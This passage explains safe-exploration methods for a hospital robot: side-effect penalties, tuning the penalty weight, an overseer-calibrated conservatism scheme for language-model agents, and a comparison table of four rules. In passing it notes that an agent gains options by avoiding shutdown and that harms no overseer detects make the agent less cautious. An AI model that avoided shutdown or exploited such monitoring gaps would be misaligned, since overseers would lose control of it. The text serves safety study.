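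Bacteria on a wheel hardly affect what the robot can do next, so the robot gets almost no penalty for carrying them. If the robot's state doesn't include contamination, adding more random rewards won't help, because no reward defined on those states can depend on contamination.

But some valuable acts change a lot. A medicine that lets a patient leave hospital may alter many of the robot's options. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in options as well as decreases because an agent gains options by avoiding being switched off, and they want to penalise that. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage desirable changes.

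The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing would have ended the run and cut off every auxiliary reward. They suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts $\lambda$ automatically and applies the idea to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. It raises $\lambda$ after an observed violation and lowers it after a safe action, which controls the long-run rate of detected violations. If nobody can detect a harm, every instance counts as a safe action and makes the agent less cautious.

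### The robot at an unmarked ward

Suppose the robot finds an open door to a ward that isn't on its map. Going through would halve its journey. The patients inside have weak immune systems, but there is no warning sign, and no labelled run has included the ward.

| Rule | What the robot probably does | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Takes its usual route, or defers if no option looks safe | A safe mentor, and a collection of models that includes the real world |
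| Asking for help | Stops and asks, if its detector registers the ward as new | A mentor who knows about the patients and can answer in time |
| Inverse reward design | Takes its usual route, if the ward has features that were absent from training | A reward that was right for the training environment, and a record of that environment |
| Side-effect penalty | Goes through, because it can come out again and has changed little | A sensible baseline, auxiliary rewards and a value for $\lambda$ |

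The side-effect penalty does worst here, but it would be the most useful rule if the robot had to squeeze past fragile equipment in a familiar corridor, where the other three would be less likely to intervene.

If the new ward has the same floor, doors and lighting as the others, the robot may not recognize it as new. It would then not ask for help or treat its reward as uncertain. Pessimism could still work in theory, because "the robot enters this ward" is an unprecedented event that a program could check from the robot's position. In practice, the designers would need an approximation that still takes this event into account.

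Asking is the most practical of the four when a hospital has staff on duty, and a single answer can settle whether the ward is safe to enter. The question should go to someone who knows the ward, because a technician watching the corridor cameras would see no reason to refuse. The designers must also decide what the robot should do if nobody replies. Waiting at the door is sensible if the robot is carrying linen, but it could also do harm if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.
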